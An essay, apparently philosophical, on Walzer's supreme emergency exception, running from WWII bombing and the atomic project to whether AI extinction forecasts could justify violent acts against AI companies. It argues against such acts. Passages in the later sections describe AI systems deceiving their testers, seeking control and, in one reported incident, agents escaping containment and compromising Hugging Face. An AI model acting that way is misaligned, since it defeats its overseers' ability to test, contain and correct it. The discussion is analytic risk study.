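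The size of the investment made the bombing harder to stop. Early in 1942, when members of Parliament questioned the policy, the Air Staff were confident that nobody could reverse it without disrupting the whole programme of war production. Aircraft that Britain had ordered when it was fighting almost alone were reaching the squadrons after it had gained powerful allies, and the squadrons' commanders wanted to use them.

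Walzer's figure of roughly 100,000 deaths at Dresden is far too high. In 2004 the city's mayor and the state parliament appointed a commission of historians to establish the death toll. DW's *Dresden Bombing* (2008) reported that the commission had confirmed 18,000 deaths, compared with earlier estimates of 25,000 to 135,000. According to DW, the commission compared police registers with many other sources, and its final report in 2010 supported the wartime police estimate of about 25,000. Oneindia (2010) traces the inflated figures partly to David Irving's 1963 book about the raid, which relied on a Nazi document that reported 202,400 deaths.

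The correction does not affect Walzer's verdict, which depends on the date of the raid and not on the number of deaths. After Dresden, Churchill himself wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He came close to admitting that his government had not given its real reasons for the bombing.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

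Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and physicists in other countries soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs were conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reasons to think Germany was ahead, including its head start on fission and evidence of its interest in heavy water, which some reactors use.

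Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to the American laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat describes how he lost this reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day. Rotblat also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, which suggested that Germany could not be close to success. But he kept working because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

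This decision is hard to fault. A German bomb was unlikely by 1944, but Rotblat could not rule it out, and the consequences would have been appalling. But the same reasoning makes such work hard to stop. Someone who starts because a danger is possible will stop only when they have strong evidence that it is not, and such evidence is seldom available when the enemy's programme is secret.

Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before. For much of the war, then, the Allies had been racing to build a bomb before Germany when Germany was no longer trying to build one. The German physicists had not known how far behind they were either. After the war the British held them in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations, and Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the news of the Allied bomb shook them.

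This does not make the original fear unreasonable. When Einstein signed the letter in 1939, he could not have known that Germany would fail. If Germany had been close to a bomb and the Allies had done nothing, people would now condemn the scientists who failed to warn their governments. Einstein later told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, but added that the danger of a German bomb was some justification.

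### Why the project went on

Rotblat asked to leave as soon as he heard about the German project. Security officers responded by accusing him, in a dossier, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. He showed that the evidence was fabricated. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos admitted that the dossier was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

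According to the CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to make its own bomb. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Those who did have scruples most often told him that they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others accepted the argument that it would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers.

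The argument about American lives deserves to be taken seriously, whatever one thinks of Walzer's objections to the bombing of Hiroshima, but scientists like Rotblat had started work for a different reason. They had agreed to build a deterrent against Germany, which surrendered more than two months before the bomb was first tested. Some would surely have refused if asked in 1939 to build an atomic bomb for use against a country that had no prospect of building its own.

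The order that silenced Rotblat made it less likely that anyone would notice the change. His colleagues could not consider his reason for leaving, because he had to pretend he was going home out of concern for his wife, who was still in Poland. Forty years later, he was not sure he would behave differently in a similar situation. He thought people tend to abandon their moral ideas once a war has begun.

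### Mistakes in the same direction

Cherwell expected too much from the bombing, and the atomic scientists overestimated the German programme. Both errors made an extreme measure look more necessary or more effective than it was. The people who made them were neither hysterical nor badly informed by the standards of their time, and they had strong reasons to want accurate answers. Walzer's requirement that leaders study the case and take the best advice would not have prevented either mistake, since Churchill heard from both Tizard and Cherwell and could not easily tell that Tizard's advice was better.

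The leaders in both cases had a better chance of correcting their mistakes later. By the middle of 1942, British leaders knew that they had powerful allies and that bombing had done little to break morale in British cities. By the end of 1944, the leaders of the atomic project knew that there was no German bomb. The new information did not stop the work in either case, because by then large organisations existed to carry it out and there were other reasons to continue. Rotblat could stop because his reason for taking part implied a condition for leaving. The British government never set such a condition for the bombing, and its secrecy kept the public from demanding one.

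Two cases cannot show how often such judgements go wrong. Both come from the same alliance in the same war, and philosophers and historians keep returning to them because so many people died. A government that took an extreme measure, averted the danger and promptly stopped would attract less criticism and less study, as would one that considered killing civilians, decided against it and survived.

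Both decisions were also made by governments, whose intelligence services, scientific advisers and rival departments could challenge their estimates. A private person who attacks an AI company, believing the attack will prevent a catastrophe, has none of these, so the wartime record is at best indirect evidence about such acts.

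## Who may invoke an emergency, and against what kind of danger

Walzer's exception is for states at war, but a people without a state can also face extermination, and an epidemic or an asteroid could destroy a country that has no enemies. If the danger is what lifts the constraint, it is hard to see why only states at war should be able to invoke the exception. But extending it increases the number of people who can decide that they face an emergency.

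### The charge of inconsistency

Walzer condemns terrorism in nearly every form. After the September 11 attacks, he wrote in *Excusing Terror* (2001) that America's own brutalities did not excuse terrorism or even make it "morally understandable". He had argued in an earlier essay that terrorism is unnecessary in a democracy, where people can press their grievances peacefully, and that it is bound to fail against a totalitarian state, which can crush any resistance.

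This is hard to reconcile with Walzer's defence of the early bombing of German cities. He defines terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political goal. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, points out that Britain's early raids on German cities fit this definition, because they killed some civilians to influence others and their leaders. The raids were also attacks on a totalitarian state. Walzer could answer that the Gestapo could arrest an underground cell but not the crew of a British bomber. That explains why rebels would seldom succeed, but not why they would be wrong to try if their chances were as good as Britain's.

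Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* applies the objection to the British columnist Kamm's judgement that al-Qaradawi, a cleric who defended suicide bombings, was evil "by definition". It discusses whether someone who accepts Walzer's exception could consistently make that judgement. Such a person could still condemn the bombings, but only after asking what danger the bombers faced and whether there was another way to avert it.

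The philosopher Tony Coady, whose argument Primoratz discusses, asks why states should be allowed an exception that other groups are denied. If Walzer extends it to insurgents who act for a threatened people, Coady sees no obvious reason to refuse it to a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend, or to a desperate individual. But the exception is plausible only because it is rare, and each extension reduces what Coady calls its "rarity value". He would therefore deny it to everyone, including states.

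Nathanson reaches the same conclusion from the way Walzer describes the danger. If a supreme emergency is a threat to everything decent, Britain faced one in 1940, but people who have lived for years under a brutal government can say they face one too. If it is a threat to exterminate or enslave a people, most rebels do not face one, but Nathanson thinks Britain did not either. Walzer could reply that Britain was defending other peoples who did face extermination, but then rebels could make the same claim on behalf of a persecuted minority.

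### Whether states are special

One reply, which fits Lund's defence of Walzer, is that the exception protects political communities. But a community can exist without a state. In 1915 the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire had their own language, church and history, and the government that ruled them was killing them. If the continuity of a people is what matters, the Armenians' continuity mattered as much as Britain's.

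This reply does help to exclude corporations. Primoratz argues that a people provides the framework for its members' whole lives. The employees of a bankrupt company lose their jobs but keep their language and country. The exception can therefore extend to stateless peoples without extending to every organisation that people depend on.

Another reply is that governments are accountable. Voters can remove them, and courts or later governments can investigate what they did. A secret armed group may answer to nobody, and several rival groups may claim to speak for the same people. These are good reasons to distrust such groups, but they do not favour states as such. British ministers denied throughout the Second World War that they were aiming at civilians, whereas a rebel movement could have an elected council and announce its policy openly.

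When Walzer reprinted his essay on terrorism in 2004, he conceded that terrorism might be justified in a supreme emergency if the oppression was genocidal, but added that no recent terrorists had faced such a threat. *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (Schwenkenbecher 2009) also quotes a 2006 article in which Walzer imagines Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s. He says he might excuse such a campaign if it had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, though he thinks this highly unlikely.

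The concession removes the contradiction but leaves a double standard. A stateless group must face genocide, while a state may act when its "survival and freedom" are in danger. Primoratz avoids this by requiring that both face the extermination or ethnic cleansing of a people. Schwenkenbecher sets a similar standard and adds three conditions. The group must have no other resort, even after appealing for international help. The killing must be proportionate, so a people may not expel another to prevent its own expulsion. And the group must declare its intentions publicly, which she hopes will make it reconsider. She thinks a group that meets all these conditions has a duty to act.

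Such cases would be extremely rare. Primoratz writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism that history may not offer a single one. He quotes Coady, who thinks the appeal to supreme emergency is too dangerous to be "publicly available", however rare the cases are supposed to be. Primoratz contrasts this view with those of Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker, who think the best set of moral rules would require people to prevent a disaster even if they had to break another rule. Which side is right depends partly on how often people would misuse a public exception and how often it would prevent a disaster. Governments and rebels often claim emergencies, so if Primoratz is right about the historical record, Coady has the better case.

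### Whether an aggressor can invoke the exception

If the exception applies to any threatened community, it may also apply to one that started the war. Waldron's question of whether an enemy could use it arises even when the enemy's people do not face extermination. Duquette (2007), in *From Rights to Realism*, asks about the more ordinary case of an aggressor that is about to lose and whose political community would not survive defeat. Germany's leaders could have invoked the exception on these grounds in 1945, when the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender and planning to occupy the whole country.

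An aggressor can usually save its people by surrendering, so Walzer's argument about Hiroshima also applies here. When surrender would not save them, it is hard to deny the aggressor the emergency exception without implying that its children matter less than other children.

Duquette also considers cases where the survival of one innocent community conflicts with that of another. If a drought left enough water for only one of two countries, and each government could save its people only by killing the other's, Walzer's argument from a government's duty to its people would seem to permit both to attack. Duquette concludes that Walzer, who believes he has found a conflict between two moralities, has instead allowed people to favour their own side. Duquette thinks killing innocent people to survive may be understandable and perhaps excusable, but is never justified.

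The difficulty arises on more than one reading of Walzer. Parsons and Wilson (2020) report in *Walzer and War* that Waldron considers supreme emergency as a legal doctrine, a moral analysis, a claim about the value of communities and an account of what politicians' role requires, and finds none satisfactory. The laws of war bind both sides equally, so a legal exception would be open to both. Enemy politicians also have a role and a community to protect, so they could appeal to these justifications too.

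### Dangers without an aggressor

Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the exception extends to epidemics, earthquakes and other dangers that nobody intends. In his main example, our community will be almost wiped out by a flu virus now emerging in a poor farming region, where people live so close to their pigs and ducks that new flu viruses keep appearing. The farmers do not know this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop the pandemic is to do something normally prohibited, such as isolating them or forcing them to take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

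Walzer's argument seems to apply, because a disease can end a community as completely as an army can. But forcing drugs on the farmers is easier to defend than bombing a city, because the plan would work just as well if every farmer survived. The farmers are also the source of the danger, though they are not to blame for it. Someone could accept the forced treatment and still refuse to kill the patient with the antibody, who endangers nobody and would have to die for doctors to save the others.

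Cases without an enemy also make it clearer what the exception permits. Sandin notes that in the usual examples, the victims belong to the group that poses the threat. This may make killing them feel like part of a fight, even though Walzer insists that German civilians had the same rights as French ones. An epidemic has no enemy, so the people sacrificed to stop it can't be mistaken for one.

Sandin thinks the extension reveals a fault in Walzer's original view. Saving a community of fifty thousand islanders from extinction might require a measure that would kill two million people around the world, so scattered that no other community would disappear. If the end of a community is worse than any number of scattered deaths, the measure would be permissible, which is hard to believe. Walzer does forbid measures that would cause an even worse disaster, but his only example of a worse one is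 the destruction of humanity. A threshold deontologist who counts lives can easily reject the measure.

Even a clear limit of this kind may be hard to apply. The scientists who built the atomic bomb calculated whether an explosion could start a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. He expects people in an emergency to be worse than usual at predicting the effects of their actions, because they are hurried and frightened.

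He also tests Orend's rules for a country in a supreme emergency, which Orend presents as advice about survival. One rule is to announce extreme measures beforehand, but the farmers might then flee and spread the virus. Another is to act only with a reasonable chance of success. People who cared only about survival would try even a drug very unlikely to work. Refusing the drug makes sense only because it would be wrong to expose the farmers to great risks for a tiny benefit to ourselves. The rules therefore seem to be moral ones. This gives Orend the guidance his critics found missing, but it undermines his claim that people in such an emergency have no morally permissible options.

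Sandin concludes that people should be extremely wary of supreme emergency arguments, particularly when there is no aggressor. He also mentions dangers that people cause without hostile intent, such as climate change. An accidental AI catastrophe would belong to this group. The people responsible are not trying to destroy anyone, so others may be able to persuade or regulate them, which is impossible with a virus and seldom works with an invader.

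### When many people can act

One government decided whether Britain would bomb German cities. If stateless groups can invoke an emergency, and dangers without an aggressor count, far more people will be able to make such decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is dangerous even if they all want what is best for everyone.

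In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects the benefits to outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the planet for all twenty. The outcome depends on the most favourable estimate instead of the average one. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

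Suppose no emergency is coming, but 20 people could each commit a forbidden act to prevent one. Even if none of them is selfish or self-deceived, each might have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the act is necessary. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them acts. With 100 people, it is more than 99%. To reduce the risk to 5% for a group of 20, each person's chance of error would have to be about 1 in 390.

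Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Rotblat may have been an example before he went to Los Alamos. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, but a memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, did more to start it. This strengthens the example, because Rotblat's silence could not have kept the idea secret.

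They propose three kinds of remedy. One is for people to share their information and reasoning, which may end the disagreement. But people may not know who else could act, sharing the information may be dangerous, and people sometimes still disagree after a full discussion.

People can also allow for the curse in their own judgement. Suppose each of the 20 would have a 30% chance of recognising a real emergency. One person's alarm is then six times as likely when the emergency is real as when it is not. But being the only one of the 20 who is alarmed is about 55 times as likely when there is no emergency. Before acting alone, people should therefore ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided not to act. They can do this without talking to anyone, though they need some idea of how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do such calculations reliably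 in practice.

The remaining remedy is to defer to the group in action, even if one still disagrees with it. This requires a rule that removes the curse and that people would accept. Plausible rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to act only if one thinks a majority would agree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

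Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote or only those able to act. If everyone affected by an emergency measure voted on it, the voters would include the people it would kill. For example, German civilians would have voted on the bombing of their cities.

Deference can also prevent people from acting when they should. The table compares rules that require different numbers of the same 20 people to agree.

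| Number who must agree | Chance of acting when there is no emergency | Chance of failing to act in a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% |
| 11 (a majority) | about 1 in 2 billion | 98% |

A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly every real emergency, because so few people recognise one. It would catch many more if most people recognised them. The table also assumes independent errors. If all 20 people relied on the same faulty intelligence report, they might all make the same mistake, and a vote would offer little protection.

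Institutions that need unanimous agreement have the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as another form of the curse. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, there is a 41% chance that at least one does.

Daniel Ellsberg's case is a historical objection to deference. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If he had deferred to the others, the public would not have learned what he knew. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider group of voters might have supported him. But they accept that deference makes things worse where people are already too reluctant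 to act alone.

Most people's reluctance to kill is not a sufficient safeguard when any one of many people can act, because one willing person can kill even if everyone else would refuse. Ellsberg's case is a poor guide to emergencies in which someone proposes to kill the innocent. Leaking documents can do serious harm, but it does not require anyone's death, so there is less reason to demand that other people agree before a leak than before a killing.

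A rule that leaves less to judge can reduce the danger from many judges. Parsons and Wilson summarise an argument for such rules by the philosopher Henry Shue, in the chapter "Keeping Exceptions Exceptional in War". Shue prefers rules without exceptions, even if they are inferior in theory, because people can follow them. Philosophers are tempted to build every justified exception into a rule, for example by forbidding attacks on noncombatants unless they are morally responsible for an unjust war. Shue thinks such a rule would be desirable in principle but dangerous in practice, because soldiers in combat lack the knowledge and composure to apply it.

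The same reasoning counts against a rule that forbids killing civilians except in a supreme emergency. Everyone who follows it has to decide whether there is an emergency, and if enough people can act, someone will probably get it wrong. Shue's argument is weaker for a cabinet, which has more time and information than a soldier under fire. It is stronger for people acting alone, who may not know that others have considered the same act and rejected it.

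## Whether forecasts of transformative AI meet the tests of probability and closeness

There is little doubt about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but a great deal about how likely it is and when it would come. News coverage can still lead people to conclude that AI has already created an emergency. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If that belief is right, the danger is extreme in kind and only a few years away.

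### How serious the harm would be

Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, far more than any threshold deontologist requires. Even a rule that demands 1,000 lives saved for each person killed would permit up to 8 million killings to prevent it. Extinction also meets the standards that don't count lives. It would end every political community at once, which meets Walzer's standard, and destroy every people, which meets Primoratz's. Absolutists accept no threshold, so for them even preventing extinction would not justify violating a constraint.

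Forecasters often group extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. It is less clear that disempowerment would be a moral disaster. Primoratz did not count enslavement as one, partly because enslaved people can still hope to become free, and permanent disempowerment would remove that hope. But people might also live comfortably under machines they could not overrule, and it is doubtful that preventing this would justify killing anyone.

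The AI harms that forecasters think most likely are much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. The survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Fifty deaths would reach Nagel's threshold if killing someone were the only way to prevent them, but financial damage alone would not reach anyone's threshold.

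The experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such an outcome comes closer to the stakes Rawls described, but it is still far less grave than conquest by Nazi Germany, and citizens sometimes restore a democracy.

### What forecasters have estimated

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

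Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the question was framed. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey team randomly assigned researchers one of three versions, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that small changes in wording did not create the result, but all three versions raised the idea of extinction.

A University College London team instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Most did not name an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. The two surveys are compatible, because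 someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation. The London team did its survey in the summer of 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a more definite event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. It asked separately about slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this happening at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the chance at 6% by 2100.

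Several prominent individuals give higher figures. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives figures for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A longer list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranges from under 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

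| Who made the estimate | What they were estimating | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
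| Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| LeCun | "Doom", without a single definition | No date | Under 0.01% |

These figures are hard to compare because they describe different events. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while the experts' 10% covers the rest of the century. If the experts' rapid-progress estimates rise evenly between 2030 and 2050, they reach only about 2% in 2036, and that 2% is for a disaster most of humanity might survive.

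### What the numbers rest on

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so people usually reason through a series of steps. They might ask whether companies will build AI that surpasses humans, whether they will fail to give it safe goals, whether it will then seek control, whether people will fail to stop it, and whether everyone will die as a result. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, given the ones before, gets 59% for the whole series, while someone who gives each step 40% gets 1%. Moderate disagreement about every step can therefore lead to an almost sixtyfold difference in the final estimate.

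Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the danger, because it covers only one route to disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) focus on cases where AI takes control, and point out that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk.

It is not always clear whether people who give a probability of doom mean it as a measurement. According to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty. Druzin and colleagues say that most of the experts who warn about extinction do not claim it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can discount it. That is a good reason for precautions, but someone who says 10% to mean "I can't rule it out" has not shown that the danger exceeds a probability floor of 5%.

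Forecasts about AI do have a track record over short periods. The research group Epoch AI examined predictions about AI progress in 2025 from a group in which half expected human-level AI by 2030 and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research and development were mostly accurate. This is some reason to trust them about how fast AI will improve, but that is only the first step in the series, and their accuracy there is little evidence of whether a more capable AI would seek control or whether people could stop it.

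Other forecasters have been too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at only 30%. By November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This is a reason not to take much comfort from slow forecasts, though one surprise does not discredit those experts.

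### Whether a detached observer would believe it

Walzer warned that governments exaggerate their enemies and that a detached observer would only sometimes believe them. For AI, it is hard to say who is detached. Employees of AI companies know the most about the technology, but some critics dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. People who work on AI safety usually chose to because they were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question much like Grace's before the event began. Surveys of AI researchers, by contrast, may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

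Superforecasters have less at stake than the experts but were slightly more inclined to expect AI to cause a major harm by 2050, so detachment does not always make people less worried.

Disagreement among experts is not evidence that the danger is small. An observer who thinks LeCun's 0.01% and a figure of 50% are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 25%, which is higher than Hinton's estimate. Someone who dismisses the danger because the experts disagree has in effect assumed that the optimists are right.

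But Walzer's observer has to find the danger convincing, and wide disagreement makes that difficult. In 1940 anyone could see that Germany had conquered France. People disagreed about what to do, but few informed people thought the chance of a German victory was one in ten thousand. Walzer thought probability figures would matter only if they were very different, as they are for AI. An observer who settles on 25% because nobody knows the answer has a much weaker justification for killing than one with evidence for that figure.

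Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show that they think catastrophe is likely, since a person could reasonably want the same because of a 1% risk of extinction or because of lesser harms.

### Three different dates

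Transformative AI's arrival, any catastrophe it causes, and the last chance to prevent that catastrophe could all fall in different years. The last chance may come long after the first transformative systems arrive if people can control them for decades, but it comes before they arrive if people lose control at once.

Most forecasts are about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met its goal of building an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's target for one kind of work, not a forecast of transformative AI, let alone of disaster. But AI that does AI research could speed up later AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand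 or control.

Other predicted arrival dates vary widely. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2047. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the 111 expect systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI is roughly AI that can match humans at most mental work.

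The slower view comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. If the panel ever did agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

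Yet the same experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, a threshold close to the usual definition of transformative AI. They may think AI can transform the world without meeting such a strict test. An AI could also be dangerous without outperforming professionals in every office job, for example if it excelled at AI research and hacking.

Wording can move these dates by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do human work at least as well as people by 2047. When the question was about "full automation of labor", the median date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Logically the two dates should be close, since machines that can do all human work could also automate it, though people might be slow to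 let them. Dates that vary this much with wording are too unstable to support an emergency measure that depends on them.

Few people give a date for the catastrophe itself, though Coxon gives the end of the decade. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, once led its work on alignment, which means giving AI goals that are compatible with human wellbeing. He sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But a loss of control need not kill anyone immediately. Growiec and Prettner consider cases in which people die as soon as AI takes over and others in which they die much later, for instance when the AI acquires some new ability.

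The last chance to act is the hardest date to estimate because it depends on the other two. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #34* discusses an argument that AI capable of improving itself is probably not much more than two years away, if current technology can produce it at all. If so, anything people must do beforehand might have to happen within two years.

### A point of no return

The strongest argument that AI already meets the tests of probability and closeness is that people may pass a point of no return without knowing it. Growiec and Prettner set out most of the reasoning. Businesses will hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors that do so will have lower costs. An AI may also take control for its own purposes, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if it has more resources and no one can shut it down. As AI keeps improving and humans do not, people will be unable to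 regain control.

If so, developers have to get the AI's goals right before it takes control. They can test weaker systems, but a system that behaves well when it could not win a conflict with humans may behave differently when it could. It might also deceive its testers. Waiting for clearer evidence would then be a mistake, because that evidence would come too late to act on. Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping AI far smarter than humans under control. For someone who accepts all this, puts the probability of extinction above 10% and thinks the last chance to prevent it may come within two years, the danger is serious and substantially likely, and the time to act is short.

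This argument explains why the harm need not be close, which the last-window view of imminence allows. But it also makes the danger very hard to check. If good behaviour might be a sign of deception, a safe AI and a dangerous one could look the same, and someone who fears the worst would have little reason to change their mind.

There would probably also be some warning. If people lose control by handing decisions to AI, they will see it happening for years. Even an AI that tries to seize control might fail at first. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused some of its most advanced development. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before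 AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A pessimist can answer that the most dangerous AI will be capable enough to avoid getting caught.

### Why the tests may not be met

The opposing argument is that every part of the supposed emergency is a forecast. In 1940 Germany had an army, had already conquered other countries and was at war with Britain. The AI that might cause extinction does not exist yet, and Hubinger, who takes the danger very seriously, thinks existing models pose little risk. Informed people disagree about whether such an AI will arrive, what goals it would have and whether it could defeat human resistance, and each of these is a separate uncertainty.

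Uncertainty about timing also makes the urgent part of the danger smaller than the headline figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the last opportunity to prevent a catastrophe will pass within two years, and a 10% chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. Waiting two years then carries a 2% risk of missing the chance to prevent a real disaster. A 2% risk of extinction is appalling, and governments should go to great lengths to reduce it. But killing someone now because the danger is "10% likely and two years away" would ignore the 80% chance that there is more time to prevent it.

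Waiting also has value, unless the pessimists are right that there will be no warning. Two more years would show whether automated research speeds up progress as much as the companies expect, and how more capable models behave. A government that used the time to restrict dangerous models would lower the risk without violating any moral constraint.

### What each view implies

These figures don't matter to absolutists, or to Coady and Nathanson, who would deny the emergency exception to everyone.

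Under Walzer's test, AI is currently "serious but not close", because the median expert puts even AGI decades away. The harm would be much nearer if Coxon's dates were right, but a detached observer has little reason to prefer them to other forecasts. However, Walzer's test might be met within weeks if AI systems were openly resisting control and companies could not contain them. Rawls requires the objective circumstances of an emergency, so a sincere belief in the danger would not be enough, even from someone at an AI company.

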